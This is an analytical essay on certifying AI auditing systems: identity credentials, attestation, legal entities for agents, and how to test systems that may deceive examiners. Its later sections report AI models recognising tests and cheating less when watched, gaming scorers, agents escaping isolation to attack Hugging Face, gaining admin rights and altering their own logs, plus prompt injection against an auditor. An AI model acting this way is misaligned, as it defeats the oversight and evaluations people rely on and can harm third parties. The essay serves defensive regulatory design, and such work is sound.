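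Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. If Teasel ran on a model that another company hosts, that company might retire the model after two years, and nobody could then repeat Teasel's tests. Marlpit would be safer with weights that it can store.

The ban on unregistered audits applies only to persons. If someone used a copy of Teasel on rented computers to sell audits under an invented name, the agency would have to find that person before it could enforce the ban.

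### How much of a developer's work do AI systems lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

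Anthropic measured itself with an index it created. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner or better it gets done.

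Even if the true share were half of what Anthropic reports, a certifier would have trouble establishing who did what. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. A monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 of its highest-priority cases a week go to humans.

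If a certifier asked a company with that many agents why a safety test had not run on a particular day, someone would have to find the agent responsible and work out which model, instructions and tools it had at the time. A list of the company's senior staff would not help much with that.

### Certify the organisation and list its systems

The simplest design is to accredit Marlpit and attach a list of the AI systems it may use, with each system's version and permitted tasks. Marlpit would answer for Teasel's mistakes just as it answers for Ruth Amory's.

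The best argument for this design is that courts already know how to hold an organisation responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state has proved nothing yet, but it was able to sue an organisation with money and directors. If Marlpit could lose its accreditation over Teasel's errors, its directors would have a strong reason to supervise Teasel. Nobody would have to decide whether Teasel had changed enough to be a different system.

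SB 813 is already close to this design. Applicants must tell the agency which technologies they propose to use, and a designated organisation must report each year any changes to the information in its application. The agency could require applicants to include AI systems and their versions in that information.

The main objection is that such a list quickly goes out of date. Teasel could change fifty times between two annual reports. The problem is worse at large companies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform.

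Hsu and colleagues propose that such a platform should have its own profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. The platform must enforce the ceiling in software, since a written policy would not stop an agent from exceeding it. Each agent's profile refers to the platform's. If a single agent exceeds the ceiling, the platform's claim is false, and every agent profile that depends on it becomes void.

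Marlpit could use this method to promise that no system it runs can send data outside a client's network. Osier would value that promise, but it covers only what Teasel can't do. It would not show that Teasel is good at finding dangerous capabilities, or help Osier's computers verify whether a program logging in is Teasel.

### Give the system a credential tied to a responsible principal

In another design, Teasel has its own credential, which names Marlpit as its principal, the party it acts for. Osier's computers check the credential whenever Teasel logs in.

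In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that make banks tie each transaction to an identifiable customer. They illustrate the need for it with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built by other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection. If each had carried a credential naming its principal, the investigators would at least have known whom to question.

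This design gives a developer much finer control than a list does. Osier could give Teasel access to the document room but not to the weights. If Teasel misbehaved, Osier could cut it off without locking out Marlpit's human staff, and Osier's logs would show which of them had opened each file.

Blycha and colleagues would go further. In their scheme, a registry records each AI system as a legal object anchored to one or more identified legal persons. The system carries machine-readable legal terms, and whenever it acts, software checks the act against those terms. They argue that today's protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to give the permission. For example, Marlpit's junior analyst might be able to give Teasel a password without having the authority to commit the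 firm to an audit.

The biggest weakness is delegation. Teasel might pass some Korean documents to another firm's translation agent, which might pass the hardest pages to a third. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each step should narrow the permissions. OAuth 2.0, the most common web standard for delegated access, handles one step well, but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several, so Osier might not be able to tell who authorized the last agent to read its documents. Until such a standard exists, a regime could forbid auditing systems to delegate. That would be inconvenient for Marlpit, but confidential documents shouldn't be passed between strangers' agents anyway.

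### Create a legal entity for the agents to run

Arbel and colleagues think naming a human will not be enough, because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its acts would count in law only if they carried its unique digital certificate. The human owner would give that certificate to an AI "manager", which could grant limited permissions to other systems.

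The attraction of this design is that nobody has to decide whether the assistant and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues want the law to aim its penalties at stable units with coherent goals, which they call "thick" identity, and they expect A-corps to become such units without anyone drawing the boundaries. Their argument goes like this:

1. Whatever goal an AI agent pursues, it needs resources, above all computing power.
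2. A-corps would hold those resources, so a manager that shared control with agents pursuing other goals would risk losing them.
3. Managers would therefore vet, test and monitor the systems to which they gave power.
4. A-corps that did this badly would lose their money and fail.
5. The survivors would each behave like a single agent, and would avoid harming people because damages would cost them resources.

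An A-corp could outlast every model inside it, just as an ordinary company remains the same company when its staff change. If California created A-corps as a kind of corporation, they would also fit the existing definitions of an AI auditor. Company law would have to change first; Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

The main objection is that the argument rests on a prediction about how AI systems will behave when they can lose money. Arbel and colleagues describe the long-run outcome they expect, but an accreditor would have to judge the first A-corps before the bad ones had failed. The threat of damages may also be too small, since an A-corp with $2 million that could steal a model worth billions would risk little compared with what it might gain. Its human owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues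 themselves list "treacherous turns" as an objection, meaning that a system might cooperate until it was strong enough to stop. That would be especially dangerous in an auditor whose job was to catch the same behaviour in other systems.

An A-corp's survival would also be weak evidence of its skill, since lenient auditors can make plenty of money. California could accredit Marlpit and also give Teasel a credential that names Marlpit, without inventing a new kind of company.

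### Weights, configuration, instance or account?

In any design, the certificate or the attached list has to identify a system. The name "Teasel" isn't enough, because Marlpit could give it to a different system at any time.

A certificate could name the model's **weights**, which an issuer can identify exactly by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently. A hash therefore suits a claim about what a model could do regardless of who deploys it, such as whether it contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen. Many developers publish a "model card" describing a model's training and test results, but a card doesn't prove that the model in use is the one it describes.

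**The weights plus instructions and tools.** Hsu and colleagues would certify the deployment, because that is where the risk arises. An agent with read-only access to a test environment is much less dangerous than the same product with live passwords. Their minimum description of a deployment includes:

- the model and its version
- the harness, meaning the software around the model, and its policy settings
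- the catalogue of tools
- the credentials and roles
- the operating environment, including who hosts the model
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force.

Where several agents work together, the description must also cover how they communicate and which of them may delegate what.

A certificate could name a **running instance**, which is one copy of the program running on one machine for perhaps an hour. This would help an investigator find out which copy opened a file. Testing each instance for competence makes little sense, because it may stop running before the test is over.

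The certificate could name an account. Osier's login system identifies the account, but Marlpit can connect a different model to it without Osier noticing. Many organisations also don't give agents their own accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 per cent treat agents as independent identities, while the others let them use shared keys or a human's credentials.

A certificate stating that Teasel is a competent auditor should therefore name its weights, instructions and tools together. Each running copy can carry a short-lived credential that refers to this certificate, and the account can show that Marlpit is responsible.

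### An update, a fine-tune and a thousand copies

Suppose an accreditor certifies Teasel in January. In February, Marlpit rewrites Teasel's instructions and adds a tool for sending email, without changing its weights. In March, Marlpit fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a few hundred old audit reports. In April, Marlpit runs a thousand copies at once for a large job.

| What the certificate names | February: new instructions and tool | March: fine-tune | April: a thousand copies |
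|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Survives | Ends | Survives |
| Weights, instructions and tools | Ends, or needs a partial retest | Ends | Survives for each copy, but does not cover how they act together |
| One running instance | Ends when Marlpit restarts the program | Ends | Covers one copy; the other 999 need their own |
| An account | Survives | Survives | Survives, even if all the copies share it |
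| Marlpit as an organisation | Survives if Marlpit followed its procedures for changes | The same | The same |

The account certificate stays valid through every change, so it provides almost no evidence about Teasel. The weights certificate is still accurate in February, but Osier would be foolish to rely on it alone, because Teasel can leak Osier's secrets once it can send email.

In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, which resembles the invented certificate for Osier's assistant, some changes void a profile, some require partial retesting and some don't affect the claim. For Teasel, correcting a spelling mistake in the report template would have no effect. Adding a tool that only reads files might require a partial retest. The fine-tune should void the certificate, since further training can change behaviour unrelated to the new material.

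Teasel would at least be much easier to retest than human auditors. A copy of it could examine a practice model with new hidden faults every night, a schedule no person would accept.

Running a thousand copies changes the risk, even though each is identical to the one that passed. If Teasel makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions and takes 100 actions a day, one copy makes a serious mistake about every 100 days, while a thousand copies make about ten a day. Extra copies also don't provide an independent check. Two human auditors who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a fault will both miss it 1 per cent of the time, but if Teasel misses a fault because of a gap in its training, all thousand copies will probably miss it. The certificate should therefore state how many copies may run at once and whether they may communicate.

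### How to bind a credential to a system

Osier's computers perform the last row of checks. They have to decide whether the program asking for access is the one named on the certificate, and no single method is enough to establish that.

**Workload identity** gives a credential to a running program. The most mature version is SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The program requests a credential from an issuing service, which checks properties such as which packaged copy of the software it is and which machine it is on, then signs a certificate that soon expires. Nobody has to enrol each copy by hand, so this would suit the thousand copies of Teasel. But Otsuka and colleagues write that it "authenticates the container and not the content", so Osier would know that an approved program was connected, but not what it was about to do.

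**Verifiable credentials** are signed statements that a system can show to anyone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, combine them with questions about the system's current state. In their scheme:

1. The agent's controller creates a pair of keys and records the public one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs.
2. An issuer checks claims about the agent, such as its permissions, and signs them.
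3. When another agent wants to deal with it, that agent sends a fresh random number and asks about its present workload or context.
4. The first agent signs its reply, including the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
5. The questioner checks the signatures and the reported state.

The questions are there because an agent can prove its identity and still misrepresent its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the work by exaggerating its abilities. They also use watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's text that anyone can test for. A watermark can link text to a model but does not show who instructed the model.

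In **hardware attestation**, the processor computes a hash of a machine's software as it loads. It then uses a key the manufacturer built in to sign the hash and a random number from the checker. The checker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine processor and compares the hash with the certified one. To cover the weights as well, the loaded software has to hash the weights file before using it. This is strong evidence of what one machine loaded, but it doesn't prove that Osier's requests go to that machine unless the machine also creates the key for the connection. Someone who possesses the machine may also be able to extract its secrets.

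**Model-substitution tests** need no special hardware. They suit the hospital group, which pays for release 4.2 of Osier's assistant and can't see whether Osier has replaced it with a smaller model to save money. Marlpit could record how the certified release answers a set of questions, and the hospitals could compare the live assistant's answers with that record. Suppose the certified release answers one trick question in a single word 90 per cent of the time, while the smaller model does so 40 per cent of the time. In 20 attempts, the hospitals would expect about 18 one-word answers from the certified release and 8 from the smaller model, so they would be unlikely to confuse the two.

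Osier could make the switch harder to notice by sending only one request in ten to the cheap model. The share of one-word answers would then fall only to 85 per cent. If the hospitals accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would need about 250 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of noticing. Osier could also send all the test questions to the certified release if it could recognise them, so the hospitals should hide the questions among ordinary records.

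| Method | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | An approved program is running in an approved place | What the program will do; often, which weights it uses |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer signed these claims, and the presenter controls the matching key | Whether the claims are still true |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine processor loaded this exact software | Whether the software is safe; whether requests reach that machine |
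| Substitution test | The live answers resemble those of the certified version | Rare differences that the questions never bring out |

### Who should keep the key?

Most of these methods depend on a private key, which Teasel can't carry in a pocket as Amory does. If Marlpit wrote the key into Teasel's instructions, anyone who could read them could copy it. A cleverly worded request might also get Teasel to print the key. All thousand copies of Teasel would also have the same key.

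Marlpit should instead keep the key in a separate signing service, where Teasel could request a signature but could not read the key. The service could check each copy's hardware attestation, issue it a credential that lasted a few minutes, and refuse further requests once Marlpit or the accreditor withdrew approval. Osier should not run this service for the audit of its own model, because it could sign favourable results in Teasel's name.

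Custody would be an even greater concern for an A-corp. Since the law would recognise acts that carried the certificate, a thief who copied it might be able to empty the A-corp's bank account or sign contracts for it. The human owner would need a way to revoke the certificate without the AI manager's cooperation.

### What a valid key can't show

Even if Marlpit does all this well, a document that Osier gives Teasel could contain a hidden instruction for any AI reader to report no problems in the next folder. This attack is known as prompt injection. If Teasel follows the instruction, its report is worthless, but the signature is still genuine because Teasel's key is valid, and every hash still matches because neither the weights nor Marlpit's instructions have changed.

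A key can also remain valid after the system changes. If Marlpit connects the fine-tuned Teasel to the old account and the signing service doesn't check hashes, Osier will see the same name and a valid signature. Only attestation of the new weights, or a test that happened to bring out a difference, would reveal the change.

An unchanged system can still behave differently from one day to the next, since, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. Evidence about a system's conduct therefore has to come from testing it and monitoring it at work, though whether the test results can be trusted is a separate problem.

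### NIST's work and the rival proposals

NIST has not yet published rules that would settle any of this. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that NIST's cybersecurity centre had issued a concept paper on agent identity, with five areas of focus and no guidance on implementation. Without that guidance, an accreditor can't test Teasel against the paper. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, had also begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

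Otsuka and colleagues also rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines on how well they handle agents. They judged that only workload identity was ready for production, and noted that even this covers only an agent's identity, not what the agent is allowed to do. A more ambitious draft at the IETF, the body that maintains many internet standards, would manage an agent's identity from creation to retirement, but its drafters had not finished the security sections.

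The newer proposals deal with different parts of the problem, and few have got beyond a design.

| Proposal | What it would add | Built? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE workload identity | A short-lived credential for each running program | Yes, in commercial products | Production-ready, according to Otsuka and colleagues |
| AgentDID, by Xu and colleagues | Portable credentials and a check of current state | Yes, as a research system | Speed and cost, on a test network |
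| Agent Reliability Profile, by Hsu and colleagues | A claim about one deployment that lapses after listed changes | Working draft with a staged plan | Evaluation method proposed |
| Registered legal objects, by Blycha and colleagues | A legally responsible person and legal terms for each system | Architecture and open protocols | Its designers list empirical validation as an open question |
| A-corp, by Arbel and colleagues | A legal entity that AI systems run | No; it needs new law | No |

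The AgentDID trial used Sepolia, a public network for testing software written for the Ethereum blockchain. Xu and colleagues report that delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees came to less than one US dollar. The scheme therefore seems fast and cheap enough for an audit that lasts weeks.

Its security claim is narrower than a certification regime needs. Xu and colleagues assume that the controller sets up the agent's identity correctly and that the issuer is careful about what it signs. They worry mainly about outsiders who forge an identity and agents that misreport their state. In an audit, the controller itself may have a reason to cheat. Marlpit could save money by registering the good version of Teasel and running a cheaper one, and Osier would have little reason to complain about an auditor that found fewer faults.

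## How should a regime examine a system that may be able to deceive it?

When an accreditor gives Marlpit's staff a practice model with hidden faults, the staff know they are being tested. That does little harm, because an auditor who lacks the skill to find a fault can't find it by trying harder to impress. Knowing about a test is more likely to distort the result when the test examines conduct. A restaurant may clean its kitchen for an announced inspection, so food inspectors often arrive without warning. The engineers in Gujarat did the same when they repeated the auditors' readings.

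A surprise inspection only works if the person being inspected can't tell it from an ordinary day. Examiners also assume that candidates can't change their own marks, and that each candidate is one person working alone. When the candidates are people, locking away the marks and spacing out the desks is usually enough. Teasel, Marlpit's automated auditor, could break all three assumptions. It might recognise the practice model and report faults there that it would leave out of a report on Osier. It might alter the file where the test software stores its answers. A thousand copies might sit the test together and share what they found.

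### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

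Those models were answering a direct question. It is harder to measure whether a model considers the matter unprompted and acts on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a grader model concluded from readings of Mythos's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

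Models write about their suspicions of being tested much less often in some evaluations than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate, but treats it as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing remarks about being tested in its written reasoning. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part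 of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Detecting a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models heed warnings. They compared a test with similar situations in real programming work, and all six did worse in the test by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models heeded the warning in 61 per cent of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified what the test was about, but in only 23 per cent when it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only roughly.

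In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. But in one episode, suspecting a test seems to have led a model to act unsafely. Its reasoning noted that the right answer might be to refuse, but the model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead.

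*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. An accreditor therefore can't correct for test awareness by taking a fixed amount off every score. It can make its tests more realistic, but the improvement may not last. OpenAI has found that a setting one generation of models takes for real can look artificial to the next.

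### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden material that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the results.

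| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. If a certificate required a time horizon below 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass or fail depending on a choice that most readers would never hear about.

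Whether to count cheating on a test as failure depends on what the certificate is for. A hospital that wants to know whether a model does honest work should count it as failure. A regulator who worries about dangerous abilities should not, because breaking into a test takes considerable skill, and a failing mark would make the model look less capable than it is. An auditor could publish the results under both rules and state how much cheating it found.

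A low cheating rate is also hard to interpret, because the rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time in the same assessment, but peralice measured a rate of about 30 per cent for it on a different set of tasks.

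METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but an examiner who treated both good and bad behaviour as suspicious could never approve anything. The examiner needs evidence that distinguishes an honest model from one that is careful not to get caught.

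### Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart

Copies of an AI system have already conferred with one another during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI switched off its filters on hacking requests and ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

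Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken in the way the instructions demand, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the shared channel quickly joined in.

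Some agents also altered the record of their own actions. METR found such changes in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. All of them were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. But METR notes that better forgeries would have been harder to find. It also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the shared messages. OpenAI copied those messages on 20 July, and it says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them.

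An accreditor should also worry about what the agents achieved as a group. METR thinks they reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An examiner who assumes that each agent only tries to maximize its own score would not plan for that. Testing a single copy of Teasel also reveals little about what a thousand copies could do together.

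*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warned in April 2026 that a model used inside the company might be able to sabotage the software that runs tests. An independent party should therefore check that software as well as the scores. The examiner should also remove impossible tasks that were included by accident, but could deliberately keep a few in a sealed environment, because any system that "passes" one has cheated.

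### How much should a pass count?

Suppose an accreditor expects 200 of every 1,000 applicant systems to be unsafe, and a safe system passes the test 95 per cent of the time, so 760 of the 800 safe systems pass. The value of a pass depends on how many of the 200 unsafe systems also pass.

| How often an unsafe system passes | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is unsafe |
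|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 760 | 10 | 1.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 760 | 100 | 11.6 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 760 | 190 | 20 per cent |

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a system is safe are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by the safe systems' pass rate divided by the unsafe systems' pass rate, which gives 76 to 1 in the top row and 7.6 to 1 in the middle row. In the bottom row the two rates are equal, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the accreditor learns nothing from the test.

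Evaluation awareness can move a test from the top row to the bottom. An unsafe system might pass 5 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real use and 95 per cent of the ones it recognises. Its overall pass rate would be 5 per cent if it recognised none of the tests, 50 per cent if it recognised half, and 95 per cent if it recognised all of them.

peralice's figures suggest that the middle row is realistic for at least one model. Suppose a test consists of ten independent runs and the model must not cheat in any of them. With a 34 per cent chance of cheating in each run, Fable 5.2 would pass 1.6 per cent of the time (0.66¹⁰). If the line about a benchmark cut that chance to 7 per cent, it would pass 48 per cent of the time (0.93¹⁰).

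More tests help only if the system can fail them independently. Three independent tests from the middle row would cut the chance that a passing system is unsafe from 11.6 to 3.5 per cent. But if an unsafe system that recognises one test recognises all three, the second and third add almost nothing. The test is also less useful if safe systems often fail it, as they might if they misread its purpose, as the models in OpenAI's study did.

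The accreditor has to estimate how often unsafe systems pass its test. Researchers already train models with known hidden faults, called model organisms, to study deception, and the accreditor could test some of these. If it tested 20 and caught every one, the true pass rate for such models could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show that the rate was below 5 per cent. Even then, deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

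### Rules for issuing the certificate

No current audit can rule out deception by a capable system. Brundage and colleagues reserve that degree of confidence for their highest AI Assurance Level, which they judged not yet feasible. A regime can still make deception harder and limit what a system would gain by succeeding.

An accreditor should start by ignoring Teasel's assurances about itself. In Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match the code, but they looked honest enough that the grader seemed to be at fault when peralice skimmed the runs. If Teasel's written reasoning mentions a plan to hide a fault, the accreditor should count that against it, since a system has little reason to invent such a plan, but should give no credit if no plan appears. Checking the reasoning this way works best if developers don't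 train models to make their reasoning look good, a restraint for which METR praised OpenAI.

The accreditor should also require evidence from several independent sources. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI considers fixed tests, monitoring in real use and adversarial audits more convincing together than any one of them alone. For Teasel, this could mean the hidden-fault test, a review of its past work for clients, and an attempt by another firm to make it misbehave. If the sources conflict, or Teasel seems to have recognised the test, the accreditor needs to be able to call the result inconclusive and refuse the certificate without finding Teasel unsafe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise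 the evaluation.

Test results and registry entries, like Teasel's signing key, need to be kept on computers that neither Teasel nor Osier can reach. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence stayed for a week on systems that some of the agents were breaking into. If the test software had immediately sent each entry to another organisation that could add entries but not change them, METR would have had a more reliable copy.

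A human should approve every certificate. Since AI agents have already used invented identities, the approval should require a hardware key that the accreditor gave that person face to face. The approver should also read a random sample of the raw evidence, because a summary may leave out an important fault.

The certificate should cover only narrow tasks, and software should enforce those limits. ExploitGym instructed the agents to use one specified method, but hundreds ignored the instruction. If Teasel is certified only to test computer security, it should have no access to Osier's files on biological risk.

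Finally, the certificate should expire soon. Besides the product changes discussed earlier, the test itself becomes less reliable over time, because questions leak and each new generation of systems detects more of the old test settings. An accreditor could set the expiry date by how long it expects its questions to stay secret and convincing, which may be only a few months.

| Rule | What it assumes | Where it fails |
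|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system's assurances | Examiners can get better evidence elsewhere | Nothing else may reveal what a system would do in a situation that nobody can stage |
| Use several independent sources | The sources don't share a blind spot | The system recognises every test, or one model grades them all |
| Keep keys and records out of reach | The organisation that holds them is secure | A bribed employee lets someone in, or the system breaks in there too |
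| Require human approval | The approver has the time and skill to refuse | Hundreds of renewals arrive each week and the approver stops reading |
| Certify narrow tasks | A task that is safe alone stays safe in combination | Several narrowly certified systems together do what none may do alone |
| Set a short validity | The next test is different | The accreditor has no budget for new questions and reuses the old ones |

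When certificates are valid for shorter periods, they need more renewals, which leaves human approvers less time for each one. The accreditor can reduce this problem by certifying fewer systems. It could also let software renew certificates for low-risk work and reserve human approval for systems that can reach model weights or unreleased models.

### What AI examiners get right and wrong

OpenAI already uses AI agents to audit its models, giving them large amounts of computing power to search for faults. According to Infobae, the agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such an audit can prove that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs in real use. The number of faults found also depends on the agents' access and computing power.

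METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows why examiners want help from AI. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents.

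The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described the use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

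METR had another problem, because its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The rest of the agents in the attack ran on another OpenAI model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

Li and colleagues tested whether models judge transcripts from their own family more leniently. They had six models rate how test-like one another's transcripts were, on a scale from 0 to 1, using only transcripts from real use. The average score was 0.498 when judge and author came from the same family and 0.521 when they didn't, a small difference. However, all six judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so replacing the judge with another company's model would not have removed that bias.

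The experiment doesn't show whether a model would overlook dangerous behaviour by a model from its own family, which matters more in an audit. An accreditor could find out by planting the same fault in transcripts from several model families and comparing how often each grader reports it in each family.

Model graders do better at narrow, repetitive work. In *SayDo*, two classifiers from different model families largely agreed on which reasoning mentioned a possible test, with agreement between 0.85 and 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In peralice's case, the automated grader was right about the cheating, while the human reader at first took its findings for errors.

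A grader's performance also depends on its instructions. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for working well with one model could do little better than chance with another. An accreditor that tests a grader should therefore list both the model and its instructions on the certificate, as it would for Teasel.

### May a model audit its maker?

In the text of AB 1405 that CalMatters reproduces, the ban on evaluating one's own work applies to the audit firm, regardless of which model the firm uses. The law's separate independence rule could still cover some cases the ban misses.

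| Who audits Osier's controls | Ban on evaluating own work | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary of Osier, using Osier's model | Applies if the subsidiary helped build the controls | Almost certainly forbids it |
| Marlpit, using an Osier model that helped write the controls | Doesn't apply, because Marlpit built nothing | Unclear; depends on how much Marlpit needs Osier's model |
| Marlpit, using Teasel, after Marlpit used Teasel to write the controls for Osier | Applies | Probably forbids it too |
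| Marlpit, using the model of one of Osier's rivals | Doesn't apply | Probably allows it, though the rival might gain from a harsh report |

Using Osier's model, as in the second row, is a problem even if the model has no loyalty to Osier. If it overlooked a weakness when writing a control, it may well overlook the same weakness when checking it. Osier could also change or withdraw the model during the audit. METR's investigation was similar to this case. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.6 Sol free of charge, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. METR disclosed all this and explained how it might have affected the findings. AB 1405 doesn't expressly require auditors to name the model that did the analysis.

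The state agency can adopt further standards on independence. If an auditor uses a model that has previously worked for a developer, the agency could treat that work as the auditor's own. Banning auditors from using the developer's model would be simpler but sometimes impractical, since a developer may refuse to send secret transcripts to a rival's computers. In that case, Marlpit could run a downloaded model on Osier's premises, or have humans and an unrelated model repeat a sample of the analysis.

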